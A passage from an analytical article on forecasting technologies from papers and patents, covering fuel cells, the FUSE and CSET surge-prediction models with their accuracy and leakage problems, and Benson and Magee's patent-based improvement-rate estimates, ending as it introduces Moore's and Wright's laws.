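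Fuel cells did find some buyers. The German company SFC sold methanol units to the military and to owners of recreational vehicles, who need power away from the grid. Suominen (2011), in *Notes on Emerging Technologies*, quotes a 2006 prediction by Finnish expert panels that fuel cells would "go commercial" within ten years. SFC's sales are enough to make that loosely worded forecast true, but a company that had built a factory to supply laptop makers would have lost its money.

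### Errors in the curve and errors in reading it

A growth-curve forecast can fail because the curve predicted the wrong number of documents or because the analyst misread what the documents meant for the technology. Better curve fitting can fix only the first problem. Weiss and colleagues' document counts for vehicles show how large the second problem can be.

| Vehicle | Papers, 1980–2019 | Patent applications, 1980–2019 | Papers per patent application |
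|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cell | 44,669 | 2,366 | 19 |
| Electric | 91,041 | 14,694 | 6 |
| Combustion-engine | 30,467 | 27,615 | 1.1 |

Even if a forecaster in 1980 had predicted every paper count in this table exactly, anyone who used those counts as a guide to adoption would have expected more fuel-cell cars than petrol and diesel cars by 2019.

Patents would have been a better guide, since fuel-cell vehicles had by far the fewest. But patent applications for fuel-cell vehicles peaked in 2005, counted by date of first filing, and a forecaster in 2006 would have seen only the rise because of the 18-month delay before publication.

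When a count levels off, the analyst still has to decide why. Chen, Chen and Lee (2010), in *Technology forecasting of new clean energy*, fitted logistic curves to US patents and judged fuel cells to be mature or approaching maturity. In *Technology forecasting and patent strategy of hydrogen energy and fuel cell technologies*, Chen, Chen and Lee (2011) concluded that fuel cells had reached maturity but hydrogen generation and storage had not. Patenting of fuel cells for vehicles stayed low after the 2005 peak, which fits their conclusion if "mature" means that the growth in patents was nearly over. If it means ready for widespread use, the conclusion was wrong for both cars and laptops.

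*Fuel-Cell Electric Vehicles*, which studied papers and patents from 1999 to 2019, judged the research topics mature but described the cars as not commercially available. Weiss and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from low and stagnant patenting that fuel-cell vehicles were in the formative phase, the earliest of four stages in their scheme. Counts can be flat either because a technology is finished or because it has stalled. To tell which, an analyst needs other information, such as sales, prices or performance compared with batteries.

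The gap between research and adoption exists partly because governments pay for much of the research. They may fund work on fuel cells to cut emissions or secure energy supplies, whether or not anyone is buying them, and the resulting papers add to the count just as papers from a thriving industry do. Suominen and Tuominen warned in 2010 that public programmes could build up hype around the technology. Suominen's dissertation went further, calling the relationship between quantitative evidence such as these counts and actual development "still unproven".

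Public support can also return after a disappointment, which a single S-curve does not allow for. Enthusiasm for hydrogen and fuel cells has risen and fallen several times in the past forty years. Weiss and colleagues found that growth in papers on fuel-cell vehicles stalled from 2018. An analyst might have taken this as a sign that output was nearing its ceiling. Governments have since adopted national hydrogen strategies, and *Mapping emerging trends in hydrogen fuel cell technology for sustainable transportation* found sustained growth in publications between 2020 and 2025, though in a much narrower sample of 364 articles.

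## Predicting which research areas will grow

A growth curve covers one technology that an analyst has already chosen. Intelligence agencies and research funders often need help making that choice, because they want to know which research areas are about to grow quickly. One approach is to divide the literature into thousands of small areas and predict whether each will surge within a few years. The forecaster then doesn't have to estimate where growth will level off or when the technology will mature.

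### FUSE and its definition of success

From 2011 to 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). The programme paid several teams to find ways to detect emerging technologies two to five years ahead, using papers and patents in English and Chinese.

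The programme's first manager, Dewey Murdick, later co-wrote the study by Klavans and colleagues, where he says the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to measure success. The programme tried ranking groups of documents by how strongly they seemed to be emerging and comparing the ranking with experts' opinions. It also tried ranking technical terms and checking how often authors later used them. Small counts distorted the growth rates, since a term that goes from two uses to six has tripled. Results also depended on the cutoff between emerging and not emerging, and information from the future leaked into the training data.

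After consulting likely users, the programme set a threshold of 33% precision and 50% recall, which gives a CSI of 25%. According to an early version of the paper by Klavans and colleagues, the threshold applied to ranked lists of terms that might become prominent. The published paper compares it to the accuracy of forecasts of a major storm three days ahead. This comparison makes the threshold easy to explain but doesn't show that analysts make better decisions with a list that is two-thirds wrong. The threshold also doesn't account for the base rate.

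Murdick and Klavans (2026), in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*, report that no FUSE team fully met the accuracy requirements while the programme lasted.

### From citations to a score

Klavans and colleagues adopted the FUSE threshold but applied it to clusters of papers instead of terms, so meeting it does not mean they solved the problem the FUSE teams fell short on. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Murdick then worked, paid for the study.

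The team built its clusters from the citations between papers. For the older of its two maps, it clustered papers from 1996 to 2012, then added each later paper to the cluster it cited most. By 2017 the map held 38.7 million papers in 91,726 clusters. The team assumed that existing groups of researchers take up most new discoveries, as specialists in carbon nanotubes did with graphene, so new work could fit into a fixed set of clusters for at least a few years.

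Next the team defined a surge, which it called exceptional growth. It measured each cluster's share of all papers published in a year, so that growth in the database as a whole would not count. It then compared the share three years after the forecast with the highest share the cluster had reached by the time of the forecast:

yearly growth = (share in target year / peak share)^(1 / years between them) − 1

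A cluster counted as surging if its share of the literature grew by more than 8% a year. The threshold comes from a business convention that separates fast-growing markets from slow ones at 10% revenue growth. Because the literature grows by about 2% a year, an 8% rise in share means roughly 10% more papers.

To count as a surge, a cluster at its peak at the time of the forecast needs a share 26% higher three years later. If it peaked two years before the forecast, its share must by then be 47% above that peak. For example, a cluster that peaked in 2012, shrank, and then grew by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017 did not count, because its growth measured from the peak was only 6.3% a year.

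This definition makes surges easier to predict, because a cluster well past its peak almost never qualifies. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 17.9% of those at their peak went on to surge, compared with 6.7% of those one year past it and about 0.1% of those three or more years past it. Flagging every cluster at its peak would have achieved a precision of 18%, a recall of 82% and a CSI of 17%, which makes it a more demanding baseline than random guessing.

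The team did better by combining four indicators. It tested ten in a probit regression, a standard method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to a yes-or-no outcome, and kept those that improved the predictions appreciably:

score = 0.292*A* + 0.473*B* + 0.100*C* + 0.113*D*

*A* measures how recently the cluster reached its peak, and *B* how recent its papers are. *C* is higher if its papers have begun citing newer work than they did over the previous ten years. *D* is based on the number of its papers in 250 leading journals. The team expressed each indicator as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all clusters. In 2014, research on software-defined networks, in which central software controls how data travels, had values of 3.47, 5.03, 0.54 and 3.12. These gave it a score of 3.80, the highest in computing. Its share of publications then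 grew by 46% a year. Measures of a cluster's size added almost nothing to the forecasts.

Finally, the team flagged the highest-scoring clusters, choosing one and a half times as many as later surged. Precision is therefore always two-thirds of recall, so a forecast that reaches 33% precision also reaches about 50% recall. This makes the FUSE threshold, which covers both measures, effectively a single test.

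### Results by field

The table shows the 2014 test on the older map for clusters with at least 20 papers. These results deserve the most weight because they don't use later citations.

| Field | Clusters | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Precision divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | 8 |
| Computing | 3,261 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | 8 |
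| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% | 12 |
| Basic physics | 877 | 1.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 31 |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | 17 |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% | 6 |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 2.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% | 14 |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% | 8 |
| Civics | 4,473 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | 6 |

The first six fields met the FUSE threshold and the last three did not. Across all nine, about 530 of roughly 1,500 flags were right, which is a precision of 35%, around nine times the base rate of 3.8%. The CSI was about 27%, well above the 17% that flagging every cluster at its peak would have achieved a year earlier, so the score contains useful information beyond the position of the peak.

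Whether a field passed depended partly on how common surges were. Flagged clusters were about six times as likely to surge as randomly chosen ones in both engineering, which passed, and civics (law, politics, economics and management), which failed badly. In infectious disease, which also failed, they were 14 times as likely, though that figure rests on only nine hits.

Klavans and colleagues noticed that the forecasts worked well in the four fields whose papers US patents cite most: biochemistry, computing, applied physics and medicine. They did not claim a causal link. The pattern is weak because it rests on only nine fields, and the forecasts also worked well in engineering and basic physics, whose papers patents rarely cite.

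Within computing, the forecasts were most useful to anyone following AI. In the discipline that combines computer vision and language, 43 of 522 clusters surged, and the forecasts had a precision of 50.8% and a recall of 76.7%. Of the ten highest-scoring clusters in all of computing, eight surged, including wireless charging for electric vehicles and the internet of things, whose share of publications grew by 55% a year. The other two fell well short. Research on monitoring the power use of household appliances grew by 4.4% a year, and research on the energy efficiency of mobile networks shrank.

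### Small clusters and hindsight

When the team included clusters of every size, neither map reached the FUSE threshold in any year. A cluster with five papers counts as surging if it has seven papers three years later, so a single productive research group can decide the outcome. The team therefore concentrated on clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year, which was also roughly the smallest size users cared about. With these larger clusters, the older map reached the threshold in every year except 2010 to 2012, a dip the team could not explain, and the newer map reached it every year.

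The restriction is reasonable, but the method passed only after it cut the map to 26,709 clusters, fewer than a third of the total. New lines of research start small, so the restriction excluded many of the areas where early warning would be most useful.

Small clusters also seem to have been affected most by information leakage. On the older map, the share of all clusters that surged fell abruptly between forecasts made from 2009 data and those made from 2010 data. The 2009 forecasts were for 2012, the last year of papers used to build the map, while the 2010 forecasts were for 2013, which the map's builders had not seen. This timing suggests a selection effect. An algorithm working in 2013 could recognise a small group of papers from 2009 as a research area only if enough related papers followed, and those later papers also made the area appear to surge. Klavans and colleagues likewise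 suggest in the early version of their paper that many tiny clusters may be products of leakage. But they also note that they added later papers mainly to larger clusters, which would have limited the growth of small ones from 2013 onwards.

Hindsight did not always improve the forecasts. The newer map drew on later citations, but six of its ten highest-scoring computing clusters for 2014 surged, compared with eight on the older map. The six were the five largest of the ten and one of the five smallest. Two of the four that did not surge were miscellaneous groups of papers with no clear theme.

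### The model in use

CSET adopted the four-indicator model for its Map of Science, a public website where anyone can look up research clusters and see which are predicted to surge. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe how they adapted the model. They merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, and obtained 126,915 clusters. Of the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the previous twelve months, they flagged the 2,000 with the highest scores, or 3.6%.

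The adapted model's CSI averaged 17% in backtests covering 2014 to 2019, so the model missed the FUSE threshold before anyone used it. That CSI corresponds to a precision of about 24 to 29% if the team flagged 1 to 1.5 times as many clusters as surged.

*Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, a 2026 article from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, gave a less favourable figure. Over time, only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged had gone on to surge. That share is the model's precision, and CSI can never be higher than precision, so the model's CSI in use was at most about 10%.

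Judging whether this beat chance requires the base rate for the same clusters. In ETO's data for its new model, which cover forecasts from 2015 to 2022, under 9% of clusters surged. These may not be the same clusters and years as those behind the 10% figure. In the original 2014 test, the base rate among clusters with at least 20 papers was 3.8%. The table shows how much the comparison with chance depends on which base rate is used. Its last column assumes that the model still flagged 3.6% of clusters, so flagging the same share at random would catch 3.6% of the surges.

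| Base rate | Precision divided by base rate | Share of surges caught |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1 | 4.0% |
| 6% | 1.7 | 6.0% |
| 3.8% | 2.6 | 9.5% |

If the base rate was 9%, random choice would be expected to give 180 hits from 2,000 flags, and the model's 200 could be luck. If it was 3.8%, random choice would give only 76, and the model clearly had some skill. The lower part of this range is more plausible for live forecasts, because data from past years may contain extra surges that appear only in hindsight. So the model probably beat chance. But even at 3.8%, its advantage over chance was less than half of what the original method achieved in civics, the original method's worst field.

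### Why it fell short

Part of the shortfall was present from the start. Rahkovsky and colleagues attributed their lower scores to their data, merged from four databases, which had sparser links between papers and therefore less distinct clusters. For example, they could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in the Chinese database to a known paper, compared with about 75% in Web of Science, another of the four.

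The adapted model also reused the original weights instead of estimating new ones for the new data, and it replaced one indicator. The original model gave a weight of 0.100 to the change in the age of the papers a cluster cites, and the adapted model gave that weight to how recently other papers had cited the cluster. This is the smallest weight, so the substitution may have made little difference.

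All of this was already true in the backtests, so it can help explain why their CSI was 17% instead of 27%, but not why precision later fell to 10%.

Small clusters are a less likely explanation than in the original study, since CSET also required 20 recent papers. Chance still matters at that size, because a cluster of 20 papers must reach about 27 three years later to count as surging, and random variation of four or five papers a year is normal. A cluster may also be at its peak only because its output was unusually high that year by chance, which raises its score just before its output falls back.

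The data changed after the forecasts began. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) reports that by late 2024 CSET still used only one of its original four databases, Web of Science, and had added others, such as OpenAlex, an open index of research. Chinese-language papers had made up about a tenth of the papers in the original clusters. Without the Chinese database, a cluster that relied on it could shrink on the map even if its researchers published as much as before.

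Research areas also split and merge. Murdick and Klavans describe a cluster from 2018 on editing images with generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two neural networks train against each other. By 2021 it had split into clusters on filling gaps in video, biometric security, video compression and controlling the images these networks generate, so the question of whether the original area surged has no single right answer.

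CSET's map reflects such changes only when its staff rebuild it. ETO's *Documentation* explains that they add new papers to existing clusters about once a month but don't create new clusters between rebuilds. The first papers in a new area therefore go into whichever old clusters they cite most. If they all go into one cluster, it may surge in a way that couldn't have been predicted from its past, and if they are spread over several, perhaps none will surge. In the latest rebuild, in 2025, staff grouped papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations, so today's clusters differ from those in CSET's first forecasts.

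The measured accuracy of forecasts for AI research can depend on the clustering algorithm's random starting point. Rahkovsky and colleagues made nine maps for each backtest period, differing only in that starting point. The critical success index (CSI) for all clusters stayed between 16% and 19%, but for AI clusters it ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the maps grouped AI papers differently.

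The model's first published forecasts covered May 2020 to May 2023, during the pandemic, whereas its backtests had ended in 2019. ETO notes that the pandemic reduced publishing worldwide, but a uniform fall would not have spoiled the forecasts, because every cluster's share would have stayed the same. Any damage would have come from uneven effects, such as laboratory closures in some fields and a surge of COVID-19 papers in others, which reduced the share of everything else.

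A single precision figure can't separate these causes. Scoring the 2020 forecasts on the original clusters in an unchanged database would show how much of the decline came from changes in CSET's data.

### Better clusters or more indicators

Murdick and Klavans conclude that most of the improvement in accuracy since FUSE came from better clusters, and less from better indicators. Forecasters did try more indicators. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) provides 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters and records which clusters surged over three and four years from 2016.

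Murdick and Klavans now predict the average number of citations that papers in a cluster will receive. Their model accounts for 67% of the variation between clusters on a 2018 map and 73% on a 2021 map. The equations from the 2021 map still accounted for 60% when applied to the 2018 one. This is good evidence of a stable relationship, but applying later equations to earlier data is not a forecast. Average citations are also probably easier to predict than surges, because some subjects attract many citations year after year. A model can do well by identifying those subjects without predicting any change. Murdick and Klavans say that their model isn't precise enough to forecast individual breakthroughs.

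CSET still predicted surges but replaced the four-indicator model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. These include its past publication counts, its age, its number of international collaborations and the types of document it contains, such as preprints and reviews. Many of the features cover 15 years, so the data go back to 2000. ETO calls the network linear. If it has no nonlinear steps between its layers, it is another weighted sum, and its advantage over the old model comes from the extra features and re-estimated weights.

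The network was trained on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, whose outcomes were known by 2025. Because surges were rare, a network could have scored well by always predicting no surge, as with Finley's tornadoes. To prevent this, CSET repeated the surging clusters in the training data until the two outcomes were balanced. It trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%. ETO reports that the network predicts much better than the old type of model.

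Testing the network on held-out clusters shows that it did not simply memorise which clusters surged, a danger with 141 features, and that what it learned also works for other clusters in the same years. This test can't show whether the network will work in later years. The training clusters included outcomes from the pandemic, so the network could learn which kinds of research grew during it and apply this to test clusters from the same period. A forecaster in 2019 could not have done so. The neural network in *Beyond S-curves* had the same advantage.

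Related clusters create a similar problem. Suppose ten clusters on language models all surged after 2022, and eight were in the training data. The network could learn what those eight had in common and use it to identify the other two. It would appear to have predicted a boom in language models, even though most of that boom was in its training data. Hindsight in the map could also make the network look more accurate than it is. If CSET calculated its historical data from the clusters it defined in 2025, a small young cluster from 2018 would be in the data partly because it later attracted papers, and the network could learn to predict growth for young clusters.

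A stricter backtest would divide the data by date. To imitate a forecaster at the end of 2022, CSET would use a map built from papers published by then and train only on forecasts from 2019 or earlier, since the outcomes of later forecasts would not yet have been known. It would then score its predictions for 2023 to 2025. In 2020, Klavans and colleagues proposed a way to build the maps for such a test, starting with the papers available in one year and updating the clusters annually without using papers from later years.

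The new network's forecasts from 2025 data cover 2026 to 2028. CSET will be able to check them in 2029, once databases include the papers from 2028.

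## Estimating rates of improvement from patent citations

CSET's network predicts how much researchers will publish on a subject, but someone choosing between batteries and fuel cells needs to know how quickly each is improving. Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee, engineers at MIT, and their colleagues have used patent citations to estimate rates of improvement for technologies whose performance nobody has tracked.

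They assume that performance grows exponentially:

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*₀ exp(*kt*)

Here *Q*₀ is performance at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is the improvement rate. For solar panels, *Q* could be watts of capacity per dollar. If *k* is 0.10, performance rises by about 10.5% a year and doubles every seven years. At higher rates, the yearly gain is well above *k*. For example, the number of transistors per processor chip grew with a *k* of 0.36, or 44% a year.

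Anyone with performance figures for enough years can measure *k* directly by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of performance. Benson and Magee estimate that finding the figures can take more than 30 hours, and for many technologies none exist. Their patent-based method takes less than three hours.

### From a patent search to a rate

The analyst first needs a set of patents that represents the technology. US examiners assign each patent to classes in both a US system and an international one, and Benson and Magee keep only the patents that fall in a relevant class of each. For milling machines, these are US class 409 and international class B23C. They then read a sample to see what share of the patents concern the technology. They accept a set if more than 65% of the sample is relevant and call it good above 80%. For their set of 5,203 solar patents, 85% of the sample was relevant.

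In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) calculated ten measures for the patents of 28 technologies and compared each with the measured values of *k*. The table shows seven of the measures.

| Measure of a technology's patents | Correlation with *k* |
|---|---|
| Average citations received within three years of publication | 0.76 |
| Average publication date of the patents they cite | 0.72 |
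| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 |
| Average citations received in all | 0.48 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 |
| Share of references to scientific papers and other non-patent literature | 0.20 |

Early citations alone account for more than half of the variation in *k*. Luck is not a plausible explanation, even though trying ten measures raises the odds that one will correlate by chance, because a correlation of 0.76 among 28 technologies would arise by chance only about three times in a million.

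The number of patents was a much worse predictor. In MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change*, Benson points out that 3D printing, with 300 to 500 patents, was improving as fast as semiconductors, with about 150,000, and concludes that there is "almost zero correlation". That slightly overstates the result, because with only 28 technologies, a correlation of 0.33 (p = 0.085) is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Still, a forecaster clearly can't estimate a technology's improvement rate from its patent count.

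Benson and Magee suggest a reason. About 90% of the citations in a technology's patents are to patents outside that technology, so its progress depends largely on outside work that every technology can draw on. Technologies differ in how well they can use that work. For example, a new material or a faster chip may help only slowly if changing one component means redesigning several others. In their view, important inventions and the quick use of new knowledge lead both to more early citations and to faster progress, and the citations themselves don't cause the improvement.

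Their preferred formula combines early citations with the average publication year. Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, give the coefficients as

*k* = −31.197 + 0.0155 × (average publication year) + 0.141 × (average citations within three years)

The estimated rate of improvement, *k*, rises by 0.141 if patents receive one more early citation each, or if they are nine years newer on average. Wind-turbine patents had an average publication year of 2002.8 and received an average of 2.17 early citations, which gives an estimated *k* of 0.152. The measured rate was 0.092.

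The formula accounts for 64% of the variation in *k*. Some of the rest may come from errors in the measured rates, a few of which rely on only five or six data points. Benson and Magee estimated that, because of such errors, even a perfect theory would account for only 80 to 84% of the variation, though they had to judge the size of the errors subjectively.

### The wait for citations

Patents collect citations slowly. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (2017) found that US patents with at least three citations took 24.9 years on average to receive the first three, compared with 3.6 years for physics papers. The patent data span about 85 years and include many old patents that inventors cited only decades later, but even patents that experts had selected as significant took 9.6 years to receive three.

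Correcting rankings for a patent's age helps only partly. A year after the significant patents were issued, the study's best ranking placed 1% of them in the top 1% of all patents. A similar ranking had placed more than 30% of milestone physics papers in the top 0.5% after a year. The correction also produces some odd results among the newest patents. Four of the 15 highest-ranked patents dated from 2010, the last year of the data, and had only one citation each.

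Benson and Magee's method is less exposed to this noise because it averages over hundreds or thousands of patents. It still requires a three-year wait after publication, on top of the two to eight years that a patent office takes to grant a patent, so the inventions are roughly five to eleven years old when their citations are counted. The team did not wait the full three years for its newest patents, as its patent sets ran to mid-2013 and it announced its predictions in April 2015. This matters most for information security, where the average patent dated from early 2010 and many had not had three full years to attract citations. The formula therefore probably underestimates that field's rate of improvement.

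A later version of the method mostly avoids the wait by using the references in new patents instead of the citations they receive. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, first measure how central each patent is in the citation network. A patent is central if it lies on chains of citations that connect many earlier patents to many later ones. They compare each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rewired networks, then rank the result against those of patents filed in the same year. For each technology, they average the scores of the patents that the technology's patents cite.

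They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of *k*:

ln *k* = *a* + *b* × (average centrality of cited patents)

Using the logarithm rules out negative rates, which Benson and Magee's formula can produce. Centrality runs from 0 to 1, and in the published estimates a rise of 0.1 almost doubles *k*. Centrality accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in ln *k* across 30 technologies, about the same share as Benson and Magee's formula accounted for in *k*.

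### The error for a single technology

An investor interested in one technology needs to know how wrong its estimated rate is likely to be, which is hard to judge from a share of variance. Triulzi and Magee's data include a measured and an estimated rate for each of the 30 technologies, so we can calculate the typical error of an individual estimate.

Nine of the 30 estimates were wrong by more than a factor of two. The largest error was for hybrid corn, whose yields rose by 1.2% a year rather than the estimated 4.8%. The corn data come from *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), which also applied the 2015 formula to corn. The errors in ln *k* have a standard deviation of about 0.61, so a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of 1.8. A 95% range extends a factor of about 3.5 above and below the estimate.

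Because *k* is in the exponent, the error grows enormously over ten years. The table applies the 3.5-fold range to four technologies.

| Technology | Measured *k* | Estimated *k* | Ten-year gain at measured rate | Ten-year gain at estimated rate | 95% range for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels (watts per dollar) | 0.095 | 0.161 | 2.6 times | 5.0 times | 1.6 to 280 times |
| Wind turbines (watts per dollar) | 0.092 | 0.066 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.2 to 10 times |
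| Batteries (watt-hours per kilogram) | 0.070 | 0.121 | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 1.4 to 69 times |
| Processor chips (transistors per chip) | 0.363 | 0.436 | 38 times | 78 times | 3.5 to 4 million times |

Nobody would believe the top of these ranges, so most of the useful information in such a forecast would come from what people already know about solar panels or chips. The forecast dates are just as uncertain. A tenfold improvement takes ln(10)/*k* years, which for solar panels is 14 years at the estimated rate, with a range from 4 to 50.

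If half of the unexplained variation comes from errors in the measured rates, as Benson and Magee's calculation suggests for their own formula, the range for *k* narrows to a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. The ten-year gain for solar panels would then be between 2 and 48 times. But these error estimates come from the same 30 technologies used to fit the line, so errors for a new technology should be somewhat larger.

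Benson and Magee (2016), in *Using Enhanced Patent Data for Future-Oriented Technology Analysis*, describe the accuracy of their formula differently, saying that estimates tend to fall within 0.10 of the measured rate. That is about one standard deviation of the errors, so roughly a third of technologies should fall outside it. The margin is much more useful for fast technologies than for slow ones, because a technology with an estimated *k* of 0.40 is almost certainly improving quickly, while one at 0.08 could be not improving at all or doubling in performance every four years.

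The estimates separate fast technologies from slow ones, correctly putting optical communications and memory chips far ahead of milling machines and aircraft. They are less reliable for technologies that improve at similar rates. The estimated rate for batteries was almost twice that for wind turbines, but batteries actually improved slightly more slowly.

Benson and Magee argue that a technology improving much faster than its rival will almost always dominate the market, apart from a few niches. Fuel cells don't fit this rule well. Their measured rate of improvement was 0.144, twice that of batteries, and the patent-based estimates also showed them improving much faster. But the fuel-cell rate is for power per dollar, while the battery rate is for energy per kilogram. Laptop buyers cared more about size and weight than cost, so a forecaster who compared the two rates would have picked the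 wrong technology.

### New technologies and new periods

A method can accurately predict *k* for a technology it has not been tried on and still fail to predict what happens next. Most of the published tests check predictions for technologies that are new to the method.

Triulzi and Magee repeatedly split their 30 technologies at random, fitted the line to one half and predicted the rates of the other half. This is reasonably close to estimating a technology's rate without performance data. They chose centrality partly because it did best in this test, so the test may slightly overstate its accuracy.

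Benson and Magee's evidence that patents can predict future progress is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They recalculated their correlations using only patents from earlier years, found that the two best measures still worked with patents up to 2001, and concluded that the method has predictive power for about 12 years. But they compared the shortened patent record with the same measured rates of improvement as before. Of the 28 performance series, 26 end by 2009 and eight end before 2001. The series for aircraft ends in 1975, a year before the patent data begin. The check therefore shows that older patents contain much the same information as newer ones, but not that anyone could have used the patents available in 2001 to predict progress from 2001 to 2013.

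The distinction would hardly matter if each technology's *k* stayed constant. Benson and Magee rely on earlier work which found that rates vary much less over time than between technologies. If that is right, a rate measured up to 2009 is a reasonable guide to the next decade, and anyone who already has a performance record can extend it and has little need for patents. Solar prices since 2009 offer a direct test of that simpler approach.

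The 2015 formula has a more specific problem with new periods, because it includes the average publication year of a technology's patents. If a forecaster reruns it a decade later and new patents have moved that average forward by five years, the estimate rises by 0.08 even if the technology is improving no faster than before. For a technology improving as slowly as wind power, that would nearly double the measured rate.

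Survivorship bias may also explain part of the link between newer patents and faster improvement. Benson and Magee suggest that new technologies attract patents, customers and researchers only if they improve faster than what already exists. Slower ones disappear before anyone collects 20 years of performance data on them. In that case, the formula would fail investors when they most want a warning, because it would overestimate the improvement rate of a new technology that is about to fail.

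### Rates for almost every technology

The method's largest application is a study led by Anuraag Singh and co-written by Magee, Triulzi and others. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the team sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and used patent centrality to estimate how fast each one improves. The rates run from 2% a year for mechanical skin treatments, such as hair removal, to 216% for a group of information-exchange systems. An earlier version of the study had a range of 1.9% to 228.8%, with a different technology at the top. More than 80% of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and most of those estimated to improve faster than computer chips are based on software and algorithms.

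These percentages seem to be values of *k* multiplied by 100. The article's chart lists computer chips at 36.5%, which matches their measured *k* rather than the 44% annual improvement that this *k* implies. If the same is true of the fastest technology, its performance would multiply by almost nine every year.

The result for software is plausible but almost untested. Singh says that people have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in software, and the 30 technologies with measured rates cover less than 15% of US patents. None of the 30 had a measured *k* above 0.65, so an estimate of 2.16 is far above any rate the team could check it against. The closest case is electronic computation, which had the highest centrality of the 30. Its estimated rate was 1.02, but its measured rate was 0.33. One technology isn't enough to show that the method exaggerates at the top of the scale,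 but it is a reason to trust software's ranking more than its estimated rates.

### The predictions of 2015

In April 2015 MIT announced that Benson and Magee had predicted improvement rates for 11 emerging technologies over the next ten years. The announcement named only the two fastest and the two slowest. Their 2016 chapter gives rates for 15 technologies, four of which already had measured rates. The remaining 11 are almost certainly the ones MIT meant.

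| Technology | Predicted *k* | Implied gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | 0.760 | 2,000 times |
| Digital representation, including virtual reality | 0.702 | 1,100 times |
| Information security | 0.454 | 94 times |
| Neural-network computing | 0.407 | 59 times |
| Water purification | 0.393 | 51 times |
| Brain scanning | 0.390 | 49 times |
| Remote flight control | 0.299 | 20 times |
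| Robotics | 0.245 | 12 times |
| Gas purification | 0.034 | 1.4 times |
| Nuclear fusion | −0.102 | None |
| Food engineering | −0.107 | None |

Benson and Magee interpret the negative rates for fusion and food engineering as very slow improvement, below 5% a year, although taken literally they mean that both technologies would get worse.

The chapter supports the method by comparing estimated and measured rates for the other four technologies. The estimate was close for 3D printing (0.39 against a measured 0.38), too low for gene sequencing (0.21 against 0.29), and too high for solar panels (0.17 against 0.09) and wind turbines (0.15 against 0.09). Benson and Magee had used all four technologies to build the formula, so even a close match is weak evidence of its accuracy for the 11 new ones.

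The ten years ended in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a check of the predictions. Most would be hard to check. The team took most of its subjects from a magazine's list of breakthrough technologies and matched them loosely to patent classes, so "mobile collaboration," for example, became online learning. The team also did not specify what would improve. Progress in online learning could mean more students per dollar or more learning per student, and a 2,000-fold gain in learning per student makes no sense. Benson and Magee themselves say it is difficult to imagine an objective measure of how well the digital world represents the real one.

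The top two predictions also apply the formula outside the range of its data. Online-learning patents received an average of 6.62 early citations and digital-representation patents 5.85, while the highest average among the technologies used to derive the formula was 4.62. There were only 197 online-learning patents.

Water purification is easier to check, because the chapter defines it as removing salt by reverse osmosis and suggests measuring the clean water produced per kilowatt-hour or per dollar. Reverse osmosis forces water through a membrane against its osmotic pressure, which for seawater is about 27 times atmospheric pressure. Desalinating seawater therefore takes at least about 0.75 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, and large plants in 2015 used about 3. Their energy efficiency could have improved at most fourfold by 2025, so the predicted 51-fold gain was impossible for seawater.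 Lowering *k* by the team's margin of 0.10 still gives a predicted gain of 19-fold.

The prediction still fails if progress is measured in water per dollar. If energy makes up a third of the cost of desalination and can fall at most fourfold, then at constant electricity prices the total cost could fall at most twelvefold, even if everything else became free. The patent set was poor by the team's own standard, since only 63% of the sampled patents were relevant. But a better set would not have fixed the underlying problem, which is that the formula doesn't account for how close a technology already is to its physical limits.

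## Cost trends in energy as a rival method

A patent-based estimate of a technology's progress is useful only if it is more accurate than extrapolating the technology's past costs, or if no cost record exists. Energy is a good field for this comparison because its product hardly changes. Unlike a television, a kilowatt-hour is the same today as it was in 1980.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters extend cost records in two main ways. Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, cost changes by a fixed percentage each year:

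*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ exp(μ*t*)

Here *p*₀ is the initial cost, and μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. A μ of −0.10 corresponds to an improvement rate of 0.10.

Theodore Wright proposed the alternative in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles:

*p* = *a* *x*^(−*w*)

where *x* is cumulative production, *a* is a constant and *w* sets how fast costs fall. If production grows exponentially, so that *x* = *x*₀ exp(*gt*), then substituting for *x* gives

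*p* = *a* *x*₀^(−*w*) exp(−*wgt*)

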